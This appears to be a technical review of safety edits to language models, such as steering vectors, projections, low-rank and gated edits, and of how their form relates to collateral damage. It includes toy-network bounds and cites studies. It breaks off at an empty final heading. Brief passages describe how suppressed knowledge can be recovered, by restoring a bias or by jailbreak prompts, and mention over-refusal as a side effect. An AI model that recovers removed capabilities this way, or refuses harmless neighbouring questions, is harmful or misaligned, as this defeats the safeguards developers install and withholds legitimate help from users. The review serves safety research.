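# Does the functional form of a safety edit limit what it can remove without collateral damage?

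## Forms of safety edit and how collateral damage is measured

A safety edit is a change to a trained AI model meant to stop an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for a weapon, flattering the user or drawing a particular living person. Developers make such edits to language models and image generators, usually because retraining from scratch would cost too much. The target behavior is the behavior or concept the edit should remove. Retained behavior is everything the edit should leave alone, such as other facts, other drawing styles and arithmetic. Collateral damage is any loss or unwanted change in retained behavior. Many popular edits have a very simple mathematical form, sometimes a single list of numbers added at one point in the model. It is unclear how much of the collateral damage comes from that simplicity.

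### Weights, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of several thousand numbers for each one. That vector is the hidden state. It passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer of a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as a sum:

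new h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′)

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens, and h′ is the hidden state after attention has added its output. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately by computing W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. The matrices W and bias vectors b are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input, while the hidden state varies. The function σ is nonlinear; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

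A safety edit can either change the model's weights permanently or alter only its hidden state while it runs. For the simplest edits, this choice matters less than it seems.

### The forms, from most to least restricted

The most restricted form adds the same vector v, called a steering vector, to the hidden state h whatever the input. A common way to compute v is to take the average hidden state on examples of wanted behavior, subtract the average on examples of unwanted behavior, and multiply the difference by a strength. Since the MLP's formula ends in "+ b₂", adding v to its output at every token is the same as changing the bias b₂ to b₂ + v. This equivalence fails if the operator adds v only at some tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) also defines steering as a change of bias, but it changes b₁, the bias inside the nonlinearity.

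A projection removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. If u is a vector of length one in that direction, the hidden state h becomes h − u(uᵀh), where uᵀh measures how far h extends along u. A projection leaves a hidden state unchanged if it has no component along u, whereas adding a vector changes every hidden state. However, a retained feature loses any part that lies along u, and Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove a bound on what must be given up to avoid this loss.

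A rank-one edit changes a weight matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For an input x, the layer then produces Wx + a(bᵀx), so the edit changes the output only along the direction a, by an amount proportional to bᵀx. ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, makes this kind of edit to an MLP's output matrix.

Projection turns out to be a special case. Take a layer that outputs Wx + b₀ and project u out of the result:

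(I − uuᵀ)(Wx + b₀) = (W − u(uᵀW))x + (b₀ − u(uᵀb₀))

Here I is the identity matrix. The edit changes W by −u(uᵀW), which is a column times a row and so has rank one. Making this edit, with the matching correction to the bias, gives the same network as projecting the layer's output. One can also project the input by replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ). Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that when W is an attention head's output matrix and a is the vector it acts on, this input-side edit subtracts exactly (Wu)(uᵀa) from what the head adds to the hidden state.

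This covers one component, but the hidden state is a running sum of contributions from many, so keeping a direction out of it everywhere requires editing every matrix that writes to it. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists these contributions as the token and position embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected a direction out of an 80-layer model while it ran, at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the direction back. Doing the same with a weight edit would mean removing that direction from about 160 matrices.

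A low-rank update replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A determines the r input directions the update responds to and B determines the r output directions it changes, with r small. LoRA, the usual way to train such an update, freezes W and learns only A and B. If Ax = 0 for an input x, the update leaves the layer's output for x unchanged, and all such inputs form the update's null space. Closed-form edits, which compute the weight change from a formula instead of training it, can preserve the outputs for a list of inputs by choosing an update whose null space contains them.

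A gated edit changes h to h + g(h)v, where g(h) is close to one on inputs that seem to contain the target and close to zero elsewhere. A more general version is h + W₂φ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are narrow matrices and φ is a nonlinear function. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes this form among its adapters. If φ is a ReLU, the edit adds nothing when every entry of W₁h is negative.

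Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight may change, so each W becomes W + ΔW with no restriction on ΔW.

| Form | Formula | Numbers stored, for one point or one square matrix of width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | h + v | 4,096 |
| Projection, one direction | h − u(uᵀh) | 4,096 |
| Rank-one edit | W + abᵀ | 8,192 |
| Low-rank update, r = 4 | W + BA | 32,768 |
| Gated edit, four switches | h + W₂φ(W₁h) | 32,768 |
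| Full fine-tuning | W + ΔW | 16,777,216 |

The forms in this list are only partly nested. Rank-one edits include projections of a single layer's output, low-rank updates include rank-one edits, and full fine-tuning includes all of these. The gated edit does not fit neatly into this order because it adds a nonlinear part that no change to a single matrix can reproduce. Hidden-state edits and weight edits also overlap. Adila and colleagues show that, for small changes inside an MLP, the two are nearly equivalent to first order.

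### Why a linear edit can have a nonlinear effect

Fixed vectors, projections and low-rank updates are all simple at the point where they act, but the layers after them are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, z − 1), and an added vector raises z by 1 on every prompt. The output rises from 2 to 3 on a prompt where z was 3, rises from 0 to 0.4 where z was 0.4, and stays at 0 where z was −5. The neuron's threshold makes the effect of a constant vector selective.

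For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues show exactly how the score of a retained skill changes as the steering dose grows. At each input, the score changes linearly until the first affected neuron switches on or off, and piecewise linearly after that. They also show that a larger dose can undo a removal that a smaller dose achieved.

In a transformer, after an attention head adds its output, the same layer normalizes the hidden state and passes it through the MLP, so an edit to the head also changes what the MLP does. Khemais derives a formula for this effect and measures it in small transformers trained on a synthetic task. Across 39 ablations, a theory that ignored the effect predicted the edited network less accurately when the effect was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), studies the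 same problem between distant layers.

A linear edit therefore need not have a linear effect. A fixed vector shifts every input alike, but the damage is not necessarily crude, because the shift may have little effect on later layers for most inputs. Those layers may just as easily amplify it on a few untested inputs.

### Silence, missing information and a model that never learned

Writers on this subject use "removal", "erasure" and "unlearning" for at least three aims. Silencing means the model no longer produces the target output. Information removal means a predictor can no longer detect from the hidden state whether the target is present. Matching means the edited model behaves like one that never trained on the target. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes behavioral suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting.

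Samanta and colleagues show that a feature can disappear from a network's output while remaining in its hidden state. Their networks compress 16 input features into a hidden state of four numbers and then reconstruct the features. They trained 30 such networks to stop reconstructing one feature while the weights that form the hidden state stayed frozen, which guaranteed that the hidden state kept the feature. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input with the feature gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection at the output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, but restoring only one bias to its old value raised it to 0.820. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) likewise reports that most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined left the supposedly deleted information recoverable from intermediate layers.

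Whether information has been removed from a hidden state depends on the kind of predictor used to test for it. Samanta and colleagues found that in some of their networks, no linear predictor could recover the target from the hidden state, but a more flexible predictor could.

Matching is the oldest and strictest of these aims. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching, which means producing a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, divide this into two aims. The first is to undo the influence of particular examples, which may change little because the model can learn the same thing from similar examples that remain. The second is to undo a behavior, which means matching a model that never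 saw any instance of it. A safety edit that aims for matching needs to meet this second, harder standard. Even a perfectly matched model can still produce problematic content by generalizing from other material, a point *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes about generative models.

What counts as collateral damage also depends on the aim of the edit. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that was trained on unauthorized mathematical reasoning and must now forget it. If a model retrained without that data would be worse at mathematics in general, then the edited model should be worse too when the aim is matching, but the same loss is collateral damage when the aim is silencing.

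### Scoring removal and damage

Most studies score silencing by how often the model fails on target prompts. The widely used WMDP benchmark contains questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and lower accuracy counts as better removal. Testing information removal requires a probe, a separate predictor that researchers train on the model's hidden states. Testing matching requires a retrained reference model, which the TOFU benchmark supplies. Yoon and colleagues object that several later studies used TOFU without the reference model and so measured silencing instead of matching.

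Testing with only ordinary prompts can make an edit look more effective than it is. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore adds a worst-case score, which is the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) can recover. Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic series of queries, however thorough, can certify that a skill has been removed from an entire continuous region of inputs. In three of the 160 small networks they tested, each with four or five inputs, the edit passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but an exact solver still found an input where the skill survived. The surviving pockets filled less than about two millionths of the input space, so they matter if an attacker is searching for them but hardly affect average use.

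Researchers usually measure collateral damage by the drop in score on a broad exam such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects. The average can hide a large loss in one subject. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* adds "boundary" questions, which are harmless but close to the removed knowledge. An imprecise edit would probably fail on these first. Refusing them because they resemble harmful questions is called over-refusal, a form of collateral damage that an exam score may miss entirely. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, use the term "specificity" for avoiding collateral damage and ask for shared benchmarks that report side effects alongside the intended effect.

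Counting changed outputs is too crude a measure of collateral damage. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, projecting out a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but the target behavior remained. A random edit of the same form is a useful baseline because it shows how much disturbance comes from editing the model at all.

A removal score or a damage score means little alone, because nearly every edit has a strength setting, and turning it up usually increases both removal and damage. Suppose edit P removes 60% of the target and lowers an exam score by one point, while edit Q removes 95% and lowers it by four. These results don't show which edit is better, since P might lower the score by ten points at 95% removal. A fair comparison sets both edits to the same level of removal and compares the damage. *Towards Effective Evaluations and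 Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes the reverse, which is to blend the old weights with the new until every method performs equally well on non-target data, then compare removal. *GRU* (2025) reports results this way, with retained performance fixed at 85%, 90% and 95%. Blending suits a comparison of forms because mixing W with W + BA gives W + αBA, an update of the same form at lower strength.

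### The question, stated precisely

Fix a model, a target and a level of removal r. Let D(F, r) be the least collateral damage that any edit of form F can cause while removing at least r, with the direction, the layer and everything else chosen as well as possible. Let G be a richer form that contains F. The damage in an actual experiment then splits into three parts:

- overlap cost, D(G, r), which even the richer form cannot avoid because the behaviors share machinery;
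- form cost, D(F, r) − D(G, r), which disappears when the editor moves to the richer form;
- search cost, the damage above D(F, r), which comes from a poor direction, layer or training objective.

One view is that simple forms are too weak, so an editor limited to one vector or one rank-one change will do much collateral damage however well they choose it. Another view is that simple forms are sufficient and cause almost no damage themselves, and that the damage people observe comes from overlap between the target and what the edit should preserve, or from a poor search for the edit. Both views could be right for different targets.

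Nobody can compute these minima for a large model, so experiments compare the best edits that researchers have found. This biases the results toward whichever form was tuned more carefully. For example, comparing a carelessly tuned vector with a carefully tuned gated module will look like proof that vectors are too weak.

### What a fair test holds fixed

To isolate the effect of an edit's form, an experiment has to hold constant the training objective, the data, the number of trainable parameters, and the edit's location and strength.

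The training objective and data are the easiest factors to hold fixed. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector per layer, a rank-4 LoRA or the full model, using the same reinforcement learning on the same problems. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, was trained and tested on grade-school problems, the less constrained forms were more accurate, with 73.8% for vectors, 76.5% for LoRA and 78.9% for full fine-tuning. On harder problems, the same models scored 48.7%, 49.3% and 40.8%, so full fine-tuning fell from best to worst. The design is the right kind for comparing forms of edit, but the experiment adds an ability instead of removing one, so it provides little direct evidence about safety edits.

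It also shows how parameter count can confound comparisons between forms. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the vectors' occasional wins to the regularizing effect of training far fewer parameters, which is an effect of size rather than form. Few comparisons separate the two as cleanly as the one in the table above between the rank-4 update and the gated edit, which store the same number of parameters and differ only in the nonlinearity.

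An edit's location in the network can change its effect even when nothing else about the edit changes. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that a trained vector at the last layer mostly made certain opening words, such as "To" and "Step", more likely, while a vector one layer earlier worked through the MLP. In the networks of Samanta and colleagues, training with the early weights frozen only hid the feature. The same objective made the feature almost unreadable when those weights could also be trained, and the AUROC of a linear probe of the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

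Edit strength is the confound that studies most often fail to control. According to *UnlearningSoup* (2026), unlearning methods in general remain highly sensitive to their settings. Comparing forms at equal removal partly addresses this, provided that each form's settings are tuned separately for that level of removal rather than borrowed from another form.

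## Proof and toy networks: when two features share a direction

The argument that linear edits are too weak starts from how networks store features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Many features seem to have their own direction in the hidden state, and the more strongly a feature is present, the further the hidden state extends along that direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model probably uses far more features than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

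*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent features in overlapping directions. A network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. When features overlap, one active feature produces weak false signals for its neighbors. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together, and because a ReLU at the output sets negative and small false signals to zero.

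The network therefore relies on a nonlinearity to separate overlapping features. A linear edit to the hidden state lacks one, so any change it makes along the target's direction also applies to the part of every retained feature that lies along that direction.

### What it costs to spare a neighbor

Samanta and colleagues turn this argument into an exact bound. Let v be the direction of the target feature B and u the direction of a retained feature A, both of length one. The cosine of the angle between them, ρ, is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The edit is a matrix P that multiplies the hidden state. Deleting B means Pv = 0, and keeping A means Pu = u.

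Split u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

u = ρv + √(1−ρ²) s

Here s has length one and is perpendicular to v. Applying P removes the part along v, which leaves √(1−ρ²) Ps = u. So P must turn s, which has length one, into a vector of length 1/√(1−ρ²). The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, so

‖P‖ ≥ 1/√(1−ρ²)

If the directions are parallel or opposite (u = v or u = −v), deleting B also deletes A, so no matrix P meets both requirements.

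Suppose feature B points along v = (1, 0) and feature A along u = (0.8, 0.6), so that ρ = 0.8. Plain projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which deletes B but also shrinks A to (0, 0.6), 60% of its original length. The oblique projection that sends (x, y) to (4y/3, y) deletes B and leaves A unchanged, but it stretches (0, 1) to (1.33, 1), 5/3 of its original length.

| Cosine ρ | Length of A left by plain projection | Least stretching that spares A |
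|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 43.6% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 14.1% | 7.09 |

The oblique map is no more complicated than the projection. In any number of dimensions it can take the form

P = I − v(v − ρu)ᵀ/(1−ρ²)

which, like the projection, is the identity minus a rank-one matrix. Plain projection measures the hidden state along v and subtracts that much of v. The oblique map also subtracts some amount of v, but it measures along a tilted direction at right angles to A. So when a projection damages A, and A is the only feature at stake, the damage is a search cost: a better choice of one vector would have avoided it.

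The stretching does harm only if another feature in the model uses the stretched direction. Suppose the model stores a third feature C along (0, 1). After the oblique edit, C also extends 1.33 units along B's old direction, and later layers may respond as if B were present. The bound is a worst case over all inputs, including ones that never occur.

The requirement is weaker if we allow some error on both features. If A may shift by up to δ, up to ε of B may remain, and the edit may stretch nothing by more than a factor K, then δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1−ρ²). At ρ = 0.99, if the edit removes B completely (ε = 0) and stretches nothing (K = 1), A must shift by at least 86% of its length.

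A linear edit cannot remove feature B without damaging feature A when their directions are parallel or opposite. A gated edit can do so when they are opposite. The map h − v·max(0, vᵀh) deletes B and leaves A alone, because the max term is zero when vᵀh is negative. The linear edit's damage in the opposite case is therefore a form cost, meaning damage that a richer form avoids. In the parallel case, the damage is an overlap cost, because equal strengths of A and B produce the same hidden state and no edit of that state can treat them differently.

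### A network with two opposite features

In their main experiments, Samanta and colleagues trained 30 networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the input. They fixed features A and B to point in exactly opposite directions. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The researchers then applied several edits to the same networks and tested each edit on the same inputs. One edit was LEACE, a formula that removes the information about a feature that a linear predictor can use.

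| Edit | Squared error on A | Average error on all 15 retained features | Detection of B at the output (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0203 | 0.0228 | 0.853 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.0457 | 0.0276 | 0.499 |
| LEACE | 0.0440 | 0.0270 | 0.502 |
| Shrink B's output weights by a factor of 17 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 | 0.853 |
| Train the output to suppress B | 0.0203 | 0.0228 | 0.504 |

Both edits to the hidden state more than doubled the error on A. A network that always outputs zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so these edits made the edited network's output for A useless. The average error over all 15 retained features rose by only about a fifth.

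Suppressing B at the output did not harm A. The design guarantees this, because each output has its own row of weights and its own bias, and with the hidden state frozen, training B's row cannot affect A's output. The experiment shows that B can be suppressed without harming A even where the bound rules out doing so with any linear edit of the hidden state.

### The same form in three places

Shrinking B's output weights is a rank-one edit because it changes only one row of the output matrix. (The researchers shrank B's bias by the same factor.) Projecting B's direction out of the hidden state also amounts to a rank-one weight change. Yet the projection ruins A, while shrinking B's output weights leaves A exactly as it was, so the place edited matters as well as the form.

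However, shrinking B's row hides B without removing it. The output becomes 17 times smaller, but it still ranks inputs with B above inputs without it just as well as before, and multiplying it by 17 undoes the edit. Setting the row and bias to zero would make the output always zero, but the hidden state would still carry B.

An edit at the input side does better. In these networks, each feature enters through its own column of the encoder, the matrix that forms the hidden state. Setting B's column to zero is also a rank-one edit, and it removes B before B mixes with anything, so A's contribution is unchanged. A linear edit fails here when it acts after the features have merged and before the output's nonlinearity has separated them. Editing the input is easier in the toy network than in a language model, which has no separate input for a concept such as bioweapons.

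Trained suppression hides B more thoroughly than shrinking does, but it can also leave B easy to recover. As the previous section described, restoring one bias to its old value brings back most of the detection (AUROC 0.82). In a larger set of 100 networks with the same opposite pair, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a false alarm rate of about 1%. It still estimated B's strength poorly. The squared error on those inputs fell from 0.397 to 0.223, while the unedited networks in the set of 30 averaged 0.141.

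B still raises its own score inside the network, but training has lowered the bias so far that the ReLU cuts the score to zero. Raising the bias makes the score nonzero again. Taking the absolute value of the hidden score made B's output larger but gave an AUROC of 0.159, because the output now responded more to A than to B. This would have passed as recovery in a test that only checked whether the output had come back.

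Perfect recovery was impossible because, with opposite directions, the hidden state carries only the difference between B's strength and A's. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. A gated edit to the hidden state would also fail on such inputs.

Recovery through the bias also depends on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias brought the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the typical size of B's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851, so B could still be detected from the output.

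### Letting the encoder change

When training could also change the encoder, B nearly disappeared from the hidden state. The length of its contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias no longer recovered B (AUROC 0.501). The average error on retained features fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Most of that improvement came from training the encoder, since a control that did so without suppressing B reached 0.0165. The results showed no sign of a trade-off between weakening B and preserving the retained features.

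To find which part of the training had weakened B, Samanta and colleagues took the networks with suppressed outputs, freed the encoder and trained on only part of the loss. Training only the 15 other outputs, with B still present in the inputs, cut B's contribution to 0.0025. Setting B to zero in the inputs left its contribution at exactly 0.2. Training only B's own output left it at 0.176. So it was mainly the loss on the retained features that removed B.

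This happens because B occurs independently of the other features in these data, so it can only disturb their reconstruction. Under simplifying assumptions, the extra error it causes is (σ²/n)·vᵀHv, where v is now B's full contribution to the hidden state, σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of features, and H measures how strongly the retained outputs respond to each direction. Training on the retained outputs shrinks v in the directions that affect them. Real targets are rarely independent of the features around them. For example, knowledge of dangerous viruses helps predict text about harmless ones, so training on the harmless text could preserve part of that knowledge.

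Even in the toy case, a faint trace of B remained. A predictor built from decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. Adding noise at a tenth of the hidden state's original size reduced the AUROC to 0.502, which is about chance.

### How many directions are left

The bound above protects one retained feature. A safety edit has to protect thousands, and a counting argument shows how the room runs out. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, and let the columns of K be the inputs whose outputs must stay the same. An edit Δ leaves them all exactly unaffected if

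(W + Δ)K = WK, which means ΔK = 0

Every row of Δ must then be orthogonal to every retained input. If inputs have d dimensions, the rows of Δ are confined to a subspace of d − rank(K) dimensions. The rank counts every independent direction that the retained inputs span, however slightly they extend along it. A thousand near-copies of one input can therefore rule out a thousand dimensions if their small differences make them linearly independent. Once the retained inputs span the whole space, the only possible edit is Δ = 0.

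In three dimensions, suppose an edit Δ must not change the outputs for two retained inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each row of Δ then has the form (0, 0, c), so the edit responds only to the third coordinate. It can still change the output for a target at (0.6, 0, 0.8), but Δ must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large as it would be without the constraint. If (0, 1, 1) must also be retained, c must be zero and no edit is possible. With a single retained input of length one, the factor is 1/√(1−ρ²), as in the earlier bound.

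The limit applies to every linear change to this one matrix, from a rank-one edit to full fine-tuning, so it is no reason to prefer a higher rank. To avoid the limit, an editor has to use a gate, change several layers or accept small errors.

In theory, a gate helps a great deal. If all inputs have the same length, which normalization makes roughly true in a transformer, a gate can open only when an input's cosine with the target exceeds that of the nearest retained input. The edit then has no effect on any retained input, however many there are. But the gate may miss paraphrases of the target if a retained input is very close to it. For example, if the nearest retained input has a cosine of 0.99 with the target, the gate stays closed for any paraphrase with a cosine of 0.99 or less.

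Several editing methods use the counting argument directly, including AlphaEdit for facts in language models and SPEED for concepts in image generators. They project the weight change onto the null space, the directions orthogonal to all the retained inputs. *EvoEdit* (2025) explains that an editor can find these directions from the matrix KKᵀ, whose size does not depend on the number of retained inputs.

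*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that in real models the retained inputs typically span the whole space, which leaves no direction for an edit that doesn't affect them at all. Practical null-space methods therefore treat weakly used directions as if they were free, so each edit leaks a little into retained knowledge. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, this leakage grew, and it often exceeded that of an older method that only penalizes changes to retained knowledge.

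A large model may still have room for linear edits, because the count treats a direction that retained inputs barely use the same as one they use heavily. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions in the layer they examined in Llama-3-8B passed AlphaEdit's usual threshold for being occupied. Almost all the others were nearly free. When they lowered the threshold to protect more directions, retained facts fared better, but edits succeeded much less often because the protected directions also carried part of the target. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the same explanation for weak edits, that projection shrinks the change most when the target overlaps with heavily used directions. The practical limit is therefore gradual and depends on how much of the target lies outside those directions.

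### When the target is a combination

Some targets are harmful only as a combination. A model may need to discuss a pathogen, and may need to explain aerosols, but should not put the two together in an answer. Let a be the hidden state's component for one topic and b the component for the other. A linear edit that leaves each topic alone has Δa = 0 and Δb = 0, so

Δ(a + b) = Δa + Δb = 0

and the combination escapes too. This is the counting limit again, since a + b lies in the space that a and b span. Adding a fixed vector does not help either, because an edit that does nothing when neither topic is present has no constant part.

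Even an approximate linear edit, with a constant added, cannot make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the edit should make a change of size 1 when both topics are present and no change otherwise. For any such edit, the change for both topics equals the sum of the changes for each topic alone, minus the change for neither, so at least one of the four cases must be wrong by a quarter or more. The edit with the smallest worst-case error makes three quarters of the intended change on the target and is wrong by a quarter on each of the three harmless cases.

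*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) shows a gated edit that meets the stricter demand. Oskin trained transformers of 125 million parameters whose MLP units multiply two switches, each between zero and one. Oskin then installed a direction for "king" in one switch of a layer 6 unit and a direction for "France" in the other. On held-out text, the unit's output peaked at 0.35 when both concepts were present and was exactly zero otherwise. The peak was low because one token rarely encodes both concepts strongly.

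The demonstration is narrow because it installs a detector, removes no behavior, and comes from one training run of a small, specially built model. Oskin also claims that an ordinary unit with a single summed input cannot make such an edit, but this claim is too strong. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the ordinary unit max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b now stand for those values, responds only when both features are present. This unit fails when strengths vary, because it gives the same output for "king" at strength two as for "king" and "France" at strength one each.

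A very simple edit can remove a combination that the model already computes. Suppose the model contains the ordinary unit max(0, a + b − 1) and uses it to produce the harmful answer. Lowering the unit's bias by one gives max(0, a + b − 2), which is zero in all four cases. Changing a bias is the same as adding a fixed vector, the most restricted form of edit, and it removes the combination without affecting either topic elsewhere. The impossibility result applies only where the model has not yet computed the combination.

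It is less clear whether real models keep a combination in one unit. In Oskin's model, switching off any single "both A and B" unit hardly changed the loss, but switching off all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. At the first layer, a rank-4 reconstruction of these units' joint output restored 95% of their contribution. At layers 9 and 10, a comparable reconstruction needed a rank of about 256. These ranks describe whole blocks of units, so a single combination might need far fewer directions.

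### Do large models have this geometry?

The bound holds for any model, but it matters only if important pairs of features overlap strongly. Features can learn nearly opposite directions without anyone imposing them. In 1,200 toy runs where Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn freely, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature somewhat rarer, which may explain part of the difference. These networks had at most 16 hidden dimensions, however, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

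The shared-direction bound hardly matters for a typical pair of features in a wide model. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a wide model can hold a huge number of features with little overlap between any two. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models, with squared overlaps shrinking in proportion to one over the width. That suggests a typical cosine of about 0.016 at a width of 4,096. Sparing a neighbor with that much overlap requires stretching of about 0.01%, and even plain projection leaves 99.99% of the neighbor's length.

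*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a proof that, even when overlaps are small, there is a computable capacity beyond which editing cannot be both perfectly local (changing nothing else) and perfectly general (covering every rewording). The proof assumes that overlaps are random and small. It rules out only perfect editing, so it doesn't imply that a single edit will cause a lot of damage.

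In real models, though, overlaps are not all small. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived how much a closed-form edit of one fact spills over onto another. If k is the input vector for the edited fact, k′ the one for a retained fact, and C a matrix that summarizes typical inputs, the retained fact receives this share of the change:

p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

In every model family tested, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, most values of the overlap p were close to zero, but a minority were much larger. Overlaps were smaller in larger models. Because p can be positive or negative, spillover from many edits may partly cancel, but most of the damage can still fall on a few features that overlap strongly with the edited ones.

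*Representational Capacity* (2026) measures how similar a model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at its input) are to one another, and finds that dozens of language models fall into two groups. In the first, mostly wider models, similarities cluster tightly around zero. In the second, mostly narrower models, the average similarity ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. An offset shared by all tokens could produce much of that similarity, but it would not by itself make two concepts hard to separate.

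Features whose directions overlap heavily tend to be related in meaning. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the Gemma-3 models. When they moved a word's vector along one scale, the model's ratings of that word on other scales shifted in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For example, making "winter" more beautiful also made the model rate it as kinder. The relationship was weaker in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. A safety edit therefore probably poses the greatest risk to the retained behaviors closest in meaning to its target.

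One could try to reduce the overlap between directions before editing. Kozlowski and colleagues tested a transformation that does this and found that the resulting directions agreed about 20% less well with human ratings of the same words, so some of the overlap carries meaning.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) explains how that can happen. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Because words occur in groups, the networks placed related words close together, and this overlap helped with reconstruction. "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct when it was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing it. "December" likewise helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Any edit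 that deletes "December" from the hidden state, gated or linear, removes this benefit, while an edit that only silences the output for "December" preserves it.

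## Information limits that apply to every form of edit

The shared-direction bound restricts only linear edits. Under a rival explanation, collateral damage comes from the edit's goal rather than its form. If the target and a retained behavior share information, removing every trace of the target also removes part of the retained behavior, and no gate or extra rank can prevent this. Researchers have studied this kind of damage mostly with concepts that are easy to label, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. They usually try to remove the concept from hidden states, which is a stricter aim than suppressing an output.

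### A table with four cells

Suppose an editor wants hidden states to reveal nothing about the dialect of a tweet but still reveal whether the tweet is happy or sad. The tweets fall into four groups:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% |

In dialect A, 80% of tweets are happy, and in dialect B only 20% are. After perfect erasure, the hidden states have the same distribution in both dialects, so any predictor that uses them labels the same share t of tweets as happy in each. Its error rate is therefore at least |t − 0.8| in dialect A and at least |t − 0.2| in dialect B. These error rates average at least 30% for any t, so average accuracy on sentiment across the two dialects can't exceed 70%, even if the original hidden states revealed sentiment perfectly.

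The same reasoning works for any yes-or-no concept and task:

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (|β| − δ)

Here p is the share of inputs with the concept, and β is the difference in how often the task label is "yes" with and without it. If erasure is imperfect, the predictor may still output "yes" at different rates for the two groups, and δ is the largest difference that the remaining information about the concept allows.

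*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 19,237 chest X-rays as a test case. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the 1,423 images with a tube and in 11% of the rest. By the formula, perfect erasure of the tube forces errors on at least 5.7% of the images, or about 1,100. By comparison, calling every lung healthy would give an error rate of 16.6%.

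### The bound for everything a hidden state contains

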